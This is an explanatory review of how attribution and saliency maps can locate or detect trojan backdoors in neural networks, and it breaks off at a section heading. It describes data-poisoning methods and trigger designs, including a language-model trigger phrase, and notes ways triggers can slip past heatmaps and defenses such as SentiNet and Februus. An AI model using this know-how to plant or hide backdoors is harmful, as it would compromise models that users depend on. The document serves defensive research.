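# Saliency and attribution maps as detectors of neural network trojans and backdoor triggers

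## Trojans, triggers and attribution maps

A trojan, or backdoor, is a behavior that someone has planted in a neural network and that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. An image classifier with a trojan might label thousands of street signs correctly but label a stop sign as a speed limit sign when it has a yellow sticker on it. Training a large network is expensive, so many users pay an outside firm to do it or download a finished model and adapt it. This exposes them to trojans because they can't easily check what went into the model.

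Attribution methods, also known as saliency methods, help explain a network's outputs by scoring how much each part of an input contributed to a given output. For an image, the scores usually take the form of a heatmap, or attribution map, laid over the picture. These maps could help detect trojans because if a sticker causes the wrong label, the heatmap for that label should be brightest on the sticker. But making that heatmap requires a picture with the sticker in it, which an investigator who only suspects that a model has a trojan often doesn't have.

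### How data poisoning plants a trojan

Attackers can edit a network's weights or architecture directly, but the most common method is data poisoning. The attacker adds the trigger to some training images, changes their labels to the class the trojan should force (the target class) and mixes them in with the rest. Training then runs as usual. In *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021) write the training loss as the sum of the error on the untouched images and the error on the poisoned ones. The network can lower both by classifying ordinary images correctly and assigning any image with the trigger to the target class.

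For a trigger that the attacker pastes onto an image, Lin, Lee and Celik (2020), in *What Do You See?*, give the stamping step as

x' = (1 − M)·x + M·Δ

Here x is the clean image and x' is the triggered one. Δ is the trigger pattern, stored as an array the same size as the image, and M is a mask with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. The multiplication is pixel by pixel, so the trigger replaces the image where M is 1 and leaves it unchanged where M is 0. To put a gray 20×20-pixel square in the corner of a 224×224 image, the attacker sets M to 1 on those 400 pixels and to 0 on the other 49,776.

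An attacker can plant a trojan with very little poisoned data. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) added around 50 poisoned images to a face recognition training set of about 600,000, and the trojan worked more than 90% of the time.

That last figure is an attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to the target class. To measure it, an experimenter stamps the trigger onto test images from every class except the target class and counts how many the model assigns to the target class. Images of the target class are left out because they would count as successes even if the trigger had no effect. The attacker also tracks accuracy on clean test images, which should barely change.

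A trojan barely changes accuracy on a clean test set because no image there contains the trigger, and because learning the extra rule seems to interfere little with the rest of what the network learns. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) gave the first demonstration. On handwritten digits, with a single bright pixel as the trigger, the trojaned networks' error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points above that of a network trained without the trojan, and sometimes below it. They failed to give the attacker's label on at most 0.09% of triggered images. On traffic signs, with a yellow square as the trigger, average accuracy on clean images was 89.3%, against 90.0% for the network without the trojan, but the trojaned network labeled 90.3% of triggered stop signs as speed limit signs. A buyer who relied on test accuracy would have accepted these networks. The researchers also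 stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and the network labeled it a speed limit sign with 95% confidence.

### Kinds of trigger

The yellow square is a visible patch, the simplest kind of trigger and the one best suited to a heatmap. It is small, sits in one place and looks the same in every image. Other kinds of trigger lack one or more of these properties.

Chen and colleagues also blended a faint pattern, either a whole cartoon of Hello Kitty or a sheet of random noise, into face photographs. The blended image is α·k + (1 − α)·x, where k is the pattern, x is the photograph and α sets the pattern's strength. This is the stamping formula with M equal to α at every pixel. With 115 poisoned images, the attack success rate passed 80%. The trigger can also be fainter in training than in the attack. In another experiment, they added a pair of purple sunglasses to the training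 images at a strength of 0.2, which a person would have trouble noticing, and used full strength in the attack. With 57 poisoned images, the success rate was above 90%.

A blended cartoon is the same in every image, but *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) uses a different trigger for each one. The researchers trained an encoder network to hide a short string of text in an image as slight noise spread over the whole picture. On a 200-class subset of ImageNet, the standard collection of labeled photographs, the attack success rate was 99.5%, and clean accuracy was 85.5%, compared with 85.8% for a normally trained model. When they moved the noise made for one image onto another, the success rate fell to 23.3%, so the triggers were largely specific to their images. On faces, though, the transplanted noise still worked 98.1% of the time, perhaps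 because faces resemble one another.

A trigger can also be a style. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Feature Space Trojan Attack of Neural Networks by Controlled Detoxification*, used an image-to-image generator that makes a photograph look as though it was taken at sunset. The pixel changes differ from photo to photo, so the attacker's secret is the generator. In their first attempts, the network learned a cruder trigger than they intended, picking up a purplish tint and ignoring the rest of the sunset look, and they had to retrain it repeatedly to remove such shortcuts. TrojAI, a research program on trojan detection run by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, included a simpler style trigger, a sepia tone or similar color filter over the whole picture. The program's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026),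 points out that these filters violate the assumption, common among detection methods, that a trigger is a compact patch.

Natural objects can serve as triggers without any image editing. For *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020), researchers photographed volunteers with and without each of seven off-the-shelf objects and trained trojaned face recognition models on the photos. In *Natural Backdoor Datasets* (2022), Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues instead searched existing photo collections for objects that often appear beside other objects, and changed only the labels. If an attacker relabels every picture of a table with a pencil on it as "chair", the pencil becomes a trigger. Nothing has been stamped onto the images, so there is no M or Δ, and the pencil looks as ordinary as everything else on the table.

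Some trojan triggers work only on images from a particular source class. *Demon in the Variant* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes a trigger that would make a face recognition system identify a crooked system administrator as the chief executive but would not affect how it identifies anyone else. The attacker adds triggered images from the source class with the target label, and triggered images from other classes with their correct labels, to the training set. When the mislabeled images made up 2% of the training data and the correctly labeled ones 0.1%, the trojan worked on 97% of triggered images from the source class and 12.1% of those from other classes. TrojAI also used source-class triggers, as well as triggers that work only in a certain position or color. When a trigger depends on the source class, the cause of the output is arguably the trigger and the object together,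 so a heatmap that highlights only the trigger would omit part of the cause.

In language models the trigger is typically a word or phrase. One of TrojAI's was "mercury laboratory thermometer".

### How attribution methods assign their scores

Every method below starts from a model, one input x and one class to explain. Let f(x) be the model's score for that class. For a triggered image, the natural choice is the target class, since that is the label that needs explaining.

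The **input gradient** is the oldest and cheapest idea. The score of pixel i is

|∂f(x)/∂xᵢ|

which is how fast the class score changes when that pixel changes by a tiny amount. A single backward pass through the network yields the value for all pixels at once. The result tends to look speckled, because neighboring pixels can have quite different gradients.

**Grad-CAM** works further inside the network. A convolutional layer produces a stack of activation maps A¹, A², and so on, each a coarse grid that records where in the image some learned feature is present. Grad-CAM first gives each map a weight wₖ, the average over the grid of ∂f/∂Aᵏ, then adds the maps up and drops negative values:

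heatmap = max(0, Σₖ wₖ·Aᵏ)

Finally, Grad-CAM stretches the grid to the size of the image. In ResNet-50, a common image classifier, the last such grid has 7 by 7 cells for a 224 by 224 pixel image. Each cell stands for a 32 by 32 pixel block, which is larger than the gray square in the stamping example. Grad-CAM heatmaps are therefore smooth blobs.

**Integrated gradients** compares the input with a baseline b, often a black image. It moves from b to x in a straight line, collects the gradient along the way and multiplies by the distance each pixel traveled:

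IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(b + s(x − b))/∂xᵢ ds

The pixel scores add up to f(x) − f(b), so the method divides the whole change in the class score among the pixels. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) note in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods* that these scores depend on the baseline b. Several later variants differ mainly in their choice of baseline.

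**Occlusion** does without gradients. It covers one region R of the image with, say, a gray square, runs the model again and records the drop:

score of R = f(x) − f(x with R covered)

The process then repeats with the square in the next position. The user needs only query access to the model, but must query it once for every position.

**LIME** (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) covers many regions at once. It cuts the image into segments, hides random subsets of them, and records the class score each time. It then fits a linear formula to those records,

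f ≈ w₀ + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …

where zⱼ is 1 if segment j was visible and 0 if it was hidden. Samples closer to the full image count for more in the fit. The weight wⱼ is the score of segment j.

**Shapley-value methods** borrow a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. The players are the parts of the input, and v(S) is the class score when only the parts in the set S are visible. The score of part i is its average contribution over every order in which the n parts could appear:

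φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|!·(n − |S| − 1)!/n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

with the sum running over all sets S that leave out i. There are 2ⁿ⁻¹ such sets, so in practice software estimates the value from a sample.

These procedures can give different scores even when all of them work as designed. Suppose a trigger has two halves, and the class score is 1 when both are visible and 0 otherwise. Occlusion measures how much the class score drops when one half is covered, so it gives each half a score of 1. The Shapley value divides the total effect of 1 between the halves according to their contributions, which are equal here, so each half gets 1/2.

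Lin and colleagues class the gradient methods and Grad-CAM as white-box, meaning that the user needs access to the network's internals, and occlusion and LIME as black-box. Someone who can reach a model only through a web service can use only the black-box methods.

### Four tasks that go by the name of detection

Papers on trojans and attribution often use "detecting" a trojan to mean any of at least four tasks, which differ in what the detector is given and what it outputs.

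| Task | Question | What the investigator must already hold | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger localization | Where is the trigger in this input? | The model and an input known to contain the trigger; the true mask as well, to grade the answer | Overlap between the marked region and the true one |
| Input filtering | Does this incoming input carry a trigger? | The model and a stream of inputs, some of them triggered; usually some clean inputs to set a threshold | Share of triggered inputs caught, share of clean inputs let through |
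| Model-level detection | Is this model trojaned? | The model, usually some clean inputs, and for many detectors a reference set of models known to be clean or trojaned | AUC, the chance that a random trojaned model ranks above a random clean one (0.5 is guessing) |
| Discovery | What is the trigger, or the hidden behavior? | The model and perhaps clean inputs; no triggered input and no description of the trigger | Whether a person or program identifies the trigger |

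Attribution maps apply most directly to locating the trigger in an image, which is also the task where the investigator knows the most beforehand. Someone who has an image and knows it is stamped with a trigger already knows that the model has a trojan.

A filter does not need to know the trigger in advance, because the attacker's input contains it. The filter must judge each input individually as it arrives. Guo and colleagues add that it must be fast, for instance in a self-driving car, and must reject few legitimate inputs. The main limitation, which Cheng and colleagues point out, is that this approach cannot tell whether a model is malicious until malicious inputs arrive. If an attacker is saving a trojan for one occasion, the filter cannot detect it before then.

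TrojAI mostly set the model-level task. Its organizers trained 19,264 models, roughly half of them with trojans, and asked competing teams for software that could identify the trojaned models in a hidden portion of the set. Reese and colleagues describe two main strategies. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in a model's parameters without running the model, and did best on smaller models when reference sets were available. This is a demanding requirement, since a buyer with one suspicious model rarely has hundreds of similar models already known to be clean or trojaned. Trigger inversion treats M and Δ in the stamping formula as unknowns. For each possible target class, an optimizer searches for a small change that pushes clean images into that class. If one class needs a much smaller change than the others, the model is suspect. False alarms were a persistent problem, because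 a badly trained network that keeps confusing two classes can closely resemble a trojaned one.

Inversion can also help with discovery, since it produces a candidate trigger along with a judgment of whether the network has a trojan. The quality of the candidate depends on the kind of trigger. Li and colleagues found that inversion recovered something like the white square in the corner when the trojan used one, but a meaningless pattern when the trojan used their image-specific noise. Feature synthesis, a related approach, generates images that strongly elicit a chosen output in the hope that a person will recognize the feature responsible. Both methods build their own inputs, which matters because, as *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023) argues, a method that works from a dataset cannot discover a trojan unless the dataset already contains the trigger features.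 Attribution maps have this limitation because they can only score what is in the image they are given.

Whoever trained the model can also search the training set for poisoned samples, which a user who received only the finished network cannot do.

### Why researchers test interpretability tools on trojans

A good share of the research on trojans and attribution is about whether attribution methods work, not about security. This is hard to test on an ordinary network because nobody knows which pixels the network relied on. One common workaround is to delete the pixels that a map highlights and check whether the class score falls. Yang and colleagues point out that an image with deleted pixels is unlike anything in the training data, so the score may fall because the image is strange. Retraining the network on such images fixes that problem, but it means testing a different network from the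 one the map was supposed to explain.

An experimenter who stamps a trojan trigger onto an image knows where the cause of the wrong answer is. Lin and colleagues therefore compare the region that a map highlights with the region they stamped. They also paste the original pixels back into the highlighted region to see whether the correct label returns. If it does, the highlighted region contained the cause of the error.

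The known answer is reliable only if the planted trigger is what changes the network's prediction. Yang and colleagues object that Lin's benchmark does not guarantee that the trigger alone accounts for the change. A trojan's maker can also be wrong about what the trigger is, as when a network learned a purple tint instead of the intended sunset. Still, for a solid patch with a high attack success rate, the stamped region is about as close to a correct answer as this field gets. An experimenter who knows the trigger can also run the harder test proposed in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, which measures how well a tool helps people find the trigger.

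## What an attribution map can reveal about a trigger in principle

Toy models with a few inputs are enough to show when an attribution map can expose a trigger. Readers can check the scores by hand, and the model's formula shows exactly what the output depends on, so a misleading score must come from the attribution method.

### A trigger with pixels to spare

Suppose a trigger has four pixels, and the trojan's output is 1 if at least two of them are present and 0 otherwise. A real trojan could easily activate on part of its trigger too. The attacker usually trains the network on the complete trigger, so training doesn't make the network depend on every pixel. A trigger that still works when partly hidden is also more useful to the attacker.

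When occlusion covers one trigger pixel in an image that contains all four, the other three keep the output at 1, so the score is 1 − 1 = 0. This holds for each trigger pixel, so the map is blank on the trigger even though the trigger is the whole cause of the output. Covering two trigger pixels at once also scores 0, but covering three brings the output down to 0, for a score of 1. Whether occlusion finds this trigger therefore depends on the size of the occluding square. A large square works if the four pixels sit together, but an attacker can put two in one corner of the image and two in the opposite corner, so that no square of reasonable size covers three.

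Shapley values do better here, giving each pixel 1/4. If the pixels are added in random order, the output switches from 0 to 1 when the second one is added, and each pixel is equally likely to be second. LIME also marks all four. If it hides each pixel half the time and counts all samples equally, each gets a weight of 3/8, because a pixel changes the output only when exactly one of the other three is visible, which happens in 3 of 8 cases.

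Gradient methods need a continuous version of the rule. Let T be the sum of the four pixel values, and let

f = ReLU(T − 1) − ReLU(T − 2)

where ReLU(z), the larger of z and 0, is the standard nonlinear step in neural networks. This gives 0 when T is 0 or 1, and 1 when T is 2, 3 or 4, as before. At T = 4 the function is flat, so the input gradient is 0 for every pixel. Integrated gradients starts at T = 0 and meets a slope only between 1 and 2, which is a quarter of the way along the path, so each pixel gets 1/4.

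Researchers call this flattening saturation. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, describe a two-input version in which both the gradient and one-at-a-time removal give 0. Their method, DeepLIFT, avoids the problem by comparing each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input. Saturation also occurs in full-size networks. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) plots the class score of an ImageNet classifier as a photograph fades in from a baseline image. The score climbs early and is nearly flat by the time the photograph is fully visible.

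Redundancy can also make attribution maps differ from one network to the next. Trigger pixels always appear together in the poisoned data, so two training runs could produce networks that rely on different ones. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove that when features are collinear, meaning so closely correlated that one can stand in for another, no importance ranking can reflect each individual model, stay the same under retraining and rank every feature. Rankings were unstable in 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed. Their results are about a feature's overall importance in a model, and many of their experiments use decision trees on tabular data, so the figure is weak evidence about heatmaps of photographs. But the same reasoning applies to heatmaps. A map that highlights only half of a sticker may be right about the network in question, just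 as a map showing only a purple tint would have been right about the early sunset trojans of Cheng and colleagues. Caraker and colleagues suggest averaging over at least 25 retrained models, but that doesn't help someone who has only one trained network.

### A trigger that needs an object

For a trigger that works only on a source class, let s be 1 when the source object is in the image and t be 1 when the trigger is, and let the trojan's output be s·t. On a triggered image of the source class, removing either the object or the trigger reduces the output from 1 to 0, just as removing either half does when a trigger needs both halves. Occlusion therefore gives the object and the trigger a score of 1 each, and the Shapley value gives them 1/2 each.

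Both methods describe the model correctly, but neither singles out the trigger as unusual. If the source class is one person's face and the trigger is a pair of glasses, the face and the glasses are equally bright in the maps. An investigator would probably expect a bright face in a face recognition system, and might not suspect the glasses.

Shapley values and integrated gradients also give the same map for models that work quite differently. The table shows the scores of s and t, in that order, when both are present and both baselines are 0.

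| Output | What it takes to reach 1 | Occlusion | Shapley value | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s·t | Both | 1, 1 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| s + t − s·t | Either one | 0, 0 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| (s + t)/2 | Both, each adding half | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |

The difference matters for neutralizing the trigger. Erasing t brings the output to 0 in the first model, leaves it at 1 in the second and halves it in the third. Occlusion distinguishes the three models because it performs this erasure, although its zeros in the second row would make it look as if nothing caused the output.

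Attribution methods can disagree about whether the trigger matters at all. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, the paper that introduced integrated gradients, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) consider a model whose output is the smaller of two inputs. When the inputs are 1 and 3, integrated gradients gives all the credit to the input with value 1, while a Shapley method gives each input 1/2. They call a preference for either result somewhat subjective. If a trojan's output is likewise the smaller of the object's strength, 1, and the trigger's strength, 3, integrated gradients gives the trigger a score of 0, even though removing it would bring the output to 0. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan acknowledge in their conclusion that the method does not address interactions between inputs.

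### A trigger in the baseline's color

Integrated gradients multiplies by xᵢ − bᵢ, the difference between a pixel's value and its baseline value, so with a black baseline, a black trigger pixel gets a score of exactly 0, however strongly the output depends on it.

Suppose the trojan fires when the source object is present and one pixel is black. Let s be 1 if the object is present and 0 if it is absent, let p be the pixel's brightness, from 0 for black to 1 for white, and let the output be s·(1 − p). On an image that fires the trojan, s = 1 and p = 0, so the output is 1. With a baseline of s = 0 and p = 0, the object gets a score of 1 and the trigger gets 0. With a baseline of s = 0 and p = 1, each gets 1/2. The scores add up to 1 in both cases, so you can't tell from the total that the first map has left out the trigger.

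Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a black image as the baseline for object recognition because it contains no objects, and advise checking that its class score is near zero. The toy model passes this check because its output on the black baseline is 0. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* shows the same effect on an ordinary photograph of a killer whale, where the map does not highlight the black parts of the animal.

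*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* compares several replacement baselines, all of which have drawbacks. One sets each pixel to the value farthest from the original. This avoids giving a pixel zero credit because it matches the baseline, but the baseline still contains a lot of information about the image. A blurred copy of the image favors fine detail, so pixels that resemble their neighbors may get less credit, which would probably dim the inside of a solid patch. Random noise can match the image by chance at some pixels. Averaging over many noise images reduces that problem, but the user then has to choose a noise distribution.

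Occlusion has a similar weakness. If the trigger is a gray square and the cover is the same gray, covering it changes nothing, so the trigger scores 0. An investigator who doesn't know the trigger's color can at least repeat the analysis with several baselines or covers and compare the maps.

### An image without the trigger

In every example so far, the trigger was in the image. An investigator who has only clean images can learn less about the trigger from an attribution map, and how much less depends on how the network combines the trigger with the rest of the image.

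Consider another trojan that needs both a source object and a trigger:

f = ReLU(s + t − 1.5)

The output is 0.5 when both are present and 0 when either is missing. On a clean image of the source class, s = 1 and t = 0, so the sum inside the ReLU is −0.5 and the gradient is 0 with respect to both s and t. The output would start to rise only once t passed 0.5. Occlusion, Shapley values and integrated gradients (the last two with a baseline of 0) also assign 0 to both inputs, so the map doesn't reveal the trojan. Shrikumar and colleagues use a similar example, a single ReLU that stays at 0 until its input passes 10. Below that point, the gradient and the gradient multiplied by the input are both 0.

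The product s·t also outputs 0 on the same clean image, so comparing outputs on clean data would not distinguish the two models. But the slope of s·t in the t direction is s, which is 1, so the gradient map is bright where the trigger would go even though the trigger is absent. This is why some detectors can extract a signal from clean data.

The investigator needs images of the right source class to find this signal, because on a clean image of any other class both s and the slope are 0. The signal also appears only in the plain gradient. Integrated gradients and occlusion coped with saturation, but they miss this signal on a clean image, because integrated gradients multiplies by t − 0, which is 0, and occlusion can't remove a trigger that is absent.

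A trained network contains many ReLUs, and some that the trojan uses may also be active on clean images. The network's behavior could therefore fall anywhere between the two formulas, and only experiments can determine where. Trigger inversion can run into the same flat stretch, since the gradient is zero for an optimizer that starts at t = 0 in the ReLU model. But the optimizer can start elsewhere, and any start above 0.5 would work.

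### What the impossibility theorems rule out

*Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves a general limit on attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to f(x) − f(b), and linear if its map for a weighted sum of two models is the same weighted sum of their maps. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular family of Shapley-value methods, have both properties.

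The theorem is about a user who sees the scores and has to choose between two claims about how the model behaves near the input, for instance that raising a feature would raise the output, or that it would lower it. Sensitivity is how often the user accepts the first claim when it is true, and specificity is how often they reject it when it is false, both for the least favorable models. Someone who ignores the map and accepts the claim 90% of the time at random has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.1. According to the theorem, a user of the map can't be sure of doing better, because

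specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

This result assumes, roughly, that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behavior near the input with any behavior farther away, a condition neural networks easily meet. It also assumes that the user's question concerns a neighborhood small enough that the score depends on what the model does outside it.

A model with one input shows the idea behind the proof. Let the input be x = 1 and the baseline 0. Completeness fixes the score at f(1) − f(0), regardless of the model's output at other values of x. Suppose one model's output rises steadily from 0 to 1, while another's rises from 0 to 2 at x = 0.5 and then falls to 1 at x = 1. Both scores are 1, but if the slopes continue past x = 1, a small increase in x raises the first model's output and lowers the second's. If a third model's output rises from 0 to 1 at x = 0.5 and returns to 0 at x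 = 1, the score is 0 even though the output depends on x.

Bilodeau and colleagues apply their results to identifying spurious features, which is close to looking for a trigger. But their theorem is a worst-case result, and ordinary training may produce networks with more structure than the worst case. This is perhaps less likely for trojaned networks, because an adversary chose some of their training data. The theorem doesn't apply to linear models, and plain gradients correctly predict the effect of very small changes. Grad-CAM and occlusion are not complete in general, so the theorem doesn't cover them either, although occlusion has already failed on the four-pixel trigger for other reasons.

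Later papers sometimes overstate the result. Caraker and colleagues describe it as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, but integrated gradients satisfies both. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, similarly read it as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. More usefully here, they argue that every attribution method depends on choices such as the baseline, the path or how features are removed, and that researchers should report those choices along with the map.

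Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, help explain when complete and linear methods are informative. They add a third condition, that a feature which never affects the output gets a score of 0, and show that for a smooth model the scores then equal

∇f(x)·(x − b) + remainder

with the multiplication done feature by feature. If the method also responds smoothly to changes in the model, the remainder is at most a constant times the number of inputs times the model's greatest curvature. A nearly linear model has little curvature, so all such methods roughly agree with its gradient. A trojan that needs two things at once can't be linear. For s·t with both present, the first term gives 1 to each input and integrated gradients gives 1/2, so the remainder is −1/2 for each, half as large as the term it corrects.

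Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then answering it by running the model many times. An investigator who already suspects a patch can test it with one query by replacing the patch and rerunning the model. The number of queries needed to find an unknown trigger this way grows exponentially with the number of features. Trying every black-and-white 3×3 patch at every position in a 224×224 image takes about 25 million queries, which is feasible, but 4×4 patches take 3.2 billion. A 20×20 patch has 2⁴⁰⁰ possible patterns, or about 10¹²⁰, in black and white alone.

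### Planted and natural features

A perfect attribution map might show that a network labeled a table "chair" because of a pencil on it. That would tell an investigator what the network used, but not whether anyone planted the association, because networks also learn many odd associations from clean data.

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that without assumptions about the data or the attack, nothing distinguishes a trigger from a natural feature. In one demonstration, they pasted computer-generated hats onto cat pictures in the ImageNet training set without changing the labels. Adding a hat to a picture of something else then made the network more likely to classify it as a cat. The poisoned pictures were fairly realistic and every label was correct, so it is hard to say what a detector should have flagged. In another demonstration, they left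 the training data unchanged and showed that adding a tennis ball to a picture made an ordinary ImageNet classifier label it "tennis ball". They also cite earlier work in which deer antlers had a similar effect on a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images.

A person looking at a heatmap would probably reason that a tennis ball is a sensible reason to answer "tennis ball", while a yellow square is no reason to read a stop sign as a speed limit sign. That seems right, but it relies on knowledge of stop signs that comes from outside the model and the map. This kind of judgment works well for a conspicuous patch and badly for a pencil or a hat.

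Existing defenses also make assumptions, and Khaddaj and colleagues point out how each can fail. Some assume that poisoned examples form a separate cluster in the network's internal activations, but an attacker who knows the defense can prevent this. Others assume that the trigger is small, which fails when the trigger is a hat. Others assume that poisoned examples do not improve the network's performance on clean data, but an attacker can get around this by poisoning images without changing their labels.

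They themselves assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. They define a feature's strength as the increase in the model's output on examples with that feature when one more such example is added to the training set. If g(k) is the average output after training on k examples with the feature, the strength is g(k + 1) − g(k). A successful trojan must be strong at some k, because g starts low and ends high. If some other feature is stronger, it would make a better trigger, and a defense would have no basis for flagging the planted one instead.

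To estimate strength, they trained 100,000 networks on random halves of CIFAR-10 for each of eight poisoning setups. They then fitted a linear formula that uses the list of included training images to predict the output on each image, much as LIME does with the segments of a picture. In seven setups, the strength estimates separated poisoned from clean training images with an AUC of at least 0.97. In the eighth, where 5% of the training images had the trigger, the AUC was only 0.61 because of saturation. Each random half already held so many poisoned images that one more made no difference, just as a third or fourth pixel made none in the toy trigger. With random subsets of 30% instead of half, the AUC rose to 0.99.

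Those figures come from testing the assumption with the true list of poisoned images. The actual detector, which has to search for the list, reached AUCs between 0.74 and 0.96. Removing the highest-scoring images and retraining raised accuracy on triggered images to between 83% and 85% in every setup, from as little as 11%, and lowered accuracy on clean images by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. Both detection and retraining require the training data.

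Khaddaj and colleagues support their indistinguishability claim with examples. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) give a formal counterpart in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, proving that no detector can work against every possible attacker unless the data can take only a very small number of values. They stress that detection can still succeed in specific settings where the detector assumes something about the attacker. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows that, under cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can plant trojans that no efficient algorithm can detect, even with full access to the network.

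## Run-time defenses that locate triggers with Grad-CAM

A run-time defense processes the images that a model receives in use, including the attacker's triggered images, so an attribution map can be used to locate the trigger. Several of these defenses make a Grad-CAM heatmap of each incoming image, then test or erase the brightest region, which they assume is the trigger. Most also assume that the trigger is a compact patch that works on any image.

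### Pasting the bright region onto other images

In *SentiNet* (2018), Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino build a filter around the fact that a trigger has to work on many different pictures. If the bright region of a heatmap is a trigger, pasting it onto other images should force the same prediction there. An ordinary object is much less likely to do that. Their method, SentiNet, has five steps:

1. Compute a Grad-CAM heatmap for the class that the network predicts, and keep every pixel brighter than 15% of the maximum.
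2. Cut the image into segments, run the network on each one, and note the two most confident predictions other than the original. Make heatmaps for those classes too, and subtract them from the first region to get tighter candidate regions.
3. Paste each candidate onto 100 clean images and count how many the network now assigns to the class it predicted for the incoming image.
4. Fill the candidate region with random noise instead, paste that onto the same clean images, and record the network's average confidence.
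5. Flag the incoming image if this pair of numbers lies well outside the range that clean images produce.

Step 2 includes a subtraction because Grad-CAM often highlights too much. On a trojaned face recognition network, the heatmap covered both the trigger and the face. Step 4 deals with large regions, which can change a prediction simply by hiding the object underneath. If noise of the same shape also disrupts the network, the region's size is probably the cause. A trigger changes many predictions even though noise over the same area leaves the network confident.

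SentiNet uses the pasting test to decide whether an image contains a trigger. Grad-CAM normally highlights something in a clean image too, so a bright region is no evidence of a trigger. The heatmap saves work by suggesting which region to cut out, since the attacker's image already contains the pattern.

Chou and colleagues tested SentiNet on two trojaned networks that other researchers had released. On the face recognition network, the trigger worked on 368 of 400 photographs. SentiNet caught 365 of those (99.2%) and flagged one of 400 clean photographs. On a road sign detector with a yellow flower as its trigger, it caught 114 of 134 successful attacks (85%) and flagged 19 of 145 clean images (13%). They think SentiNet did worse on road signs because the heatmap was coarser, with 12×12 cells compared with 16×16 for the face network, so the cutouts probably included more of the surrounding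 sign.

SentiNet also detects adversarial patches, which are patterns that an attacker optimizes to fool an ordinary network with no trojan in it. It caught 98.5% of these, with false alarms on 4.8% of clean images. In video of a banana with a printed patch next to it, SentiNet caught 93.7% of the frames with the patch and wrongly flagged 9.8% of the frames without it. Catching both trojan triggers and adversarial patches is useful in a filter, but it means that even a correct alarm doesn't establish that the model has a trojan.

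The pasting test should fail on a trigger that needs a particular source class. The trigger in *Demon in the Variant*, for example, would change only about 12 predictions if pasted onto 100 images from other classes. Chou and colleagues acknowledge that patches that work only on specific images may defeat SentiNet, as may scattered or very large triggers. SentiNet also takes about 2.5 seconds per image, mostly for segmentation. They consider this acceptable for face recognition but possibly too slow for a self-driving car.

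### Erasing the bright region

A self-driving car can't discard a suspicious image of a stop sign and wait for a better one. *Februus* (Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2019) therefore cleans every image without first testing whether it is suspicious. It scales the Grad-CAM heatmap to run from 0 to 1 and covers everything above a threshold with a neutral color. A second network fills in what was probably there, and the classifier labels the repaired image. When the covered areas were not filled in, accuracy fell by as much as 10%.

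The painting network is a generative adversarial network, which learns to produce images that other networks, called discriminators, can't tell from real ones. Doan and colleagues trained it on unlabeled pictures with gray boxes of random sizes in random places, since a defender doesn't know where a trigger will be. One discriminator evaluated the whole picture and another evaluated only the repaired part.

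Lowering Februus's threshold erases more of the trigger but also more of the rest of the image. For each dataset, Doan and colleagues erased as much as they could while keeping the loss of accuracy on clean images below 2%, which gave thresholds between 0.5 and 0.8. The triggers included a flower, a Post-it note, a flag on a shirt and a facial tattoo.

| Dataset | Attack success rate without Februus | With Februus | Clean accuracy without Februus | With Februus |
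|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 0.25% | 90.79% | 90.18% |
| German traffic signs | 100% | 0.00% | 96.78% | 95.13% |
| Belgian traffic signs | 100% | 0.12% | 97.04% | 95.60% |
| Faces | 100% | 0.00% | 91.86% | 91.79% |

Februus added 6 to 30 milliseconds per image. It also usually restored the correct label, with accuracy on repaired triggered images within a percentage point of accuracy on clean ones. Even triggers covering a quarter of a German traffic sign succeeded only 1.93% of the time, although accuracy on the repaired images fell to 80.61% because the inpainting network had to fill in such a large area.

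A source-class trigger was harder to remove. Doan and colleagues trained a face recognition network with a trigger meant to work on 50 of its 170 people. Februus cut the attack success rate on those people from 97.95% to 15.24%, and they report that cutting it further would have lowered accuracy. In the toy model of such a trojan, the object and the trigger should get equal credit, so a heatmap may well highlight the face as well as the trigger. Even so, 15% is probably better than the pasting test would achieve here.

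Februus depends on the heatmap more than SentiNet does, because no later step checks whether Februus left part of a trigger in place. SentiNet's pasting test may still give the right result when the region it cuts out includes some extra background.

### Using the heatmap only to narrow a search

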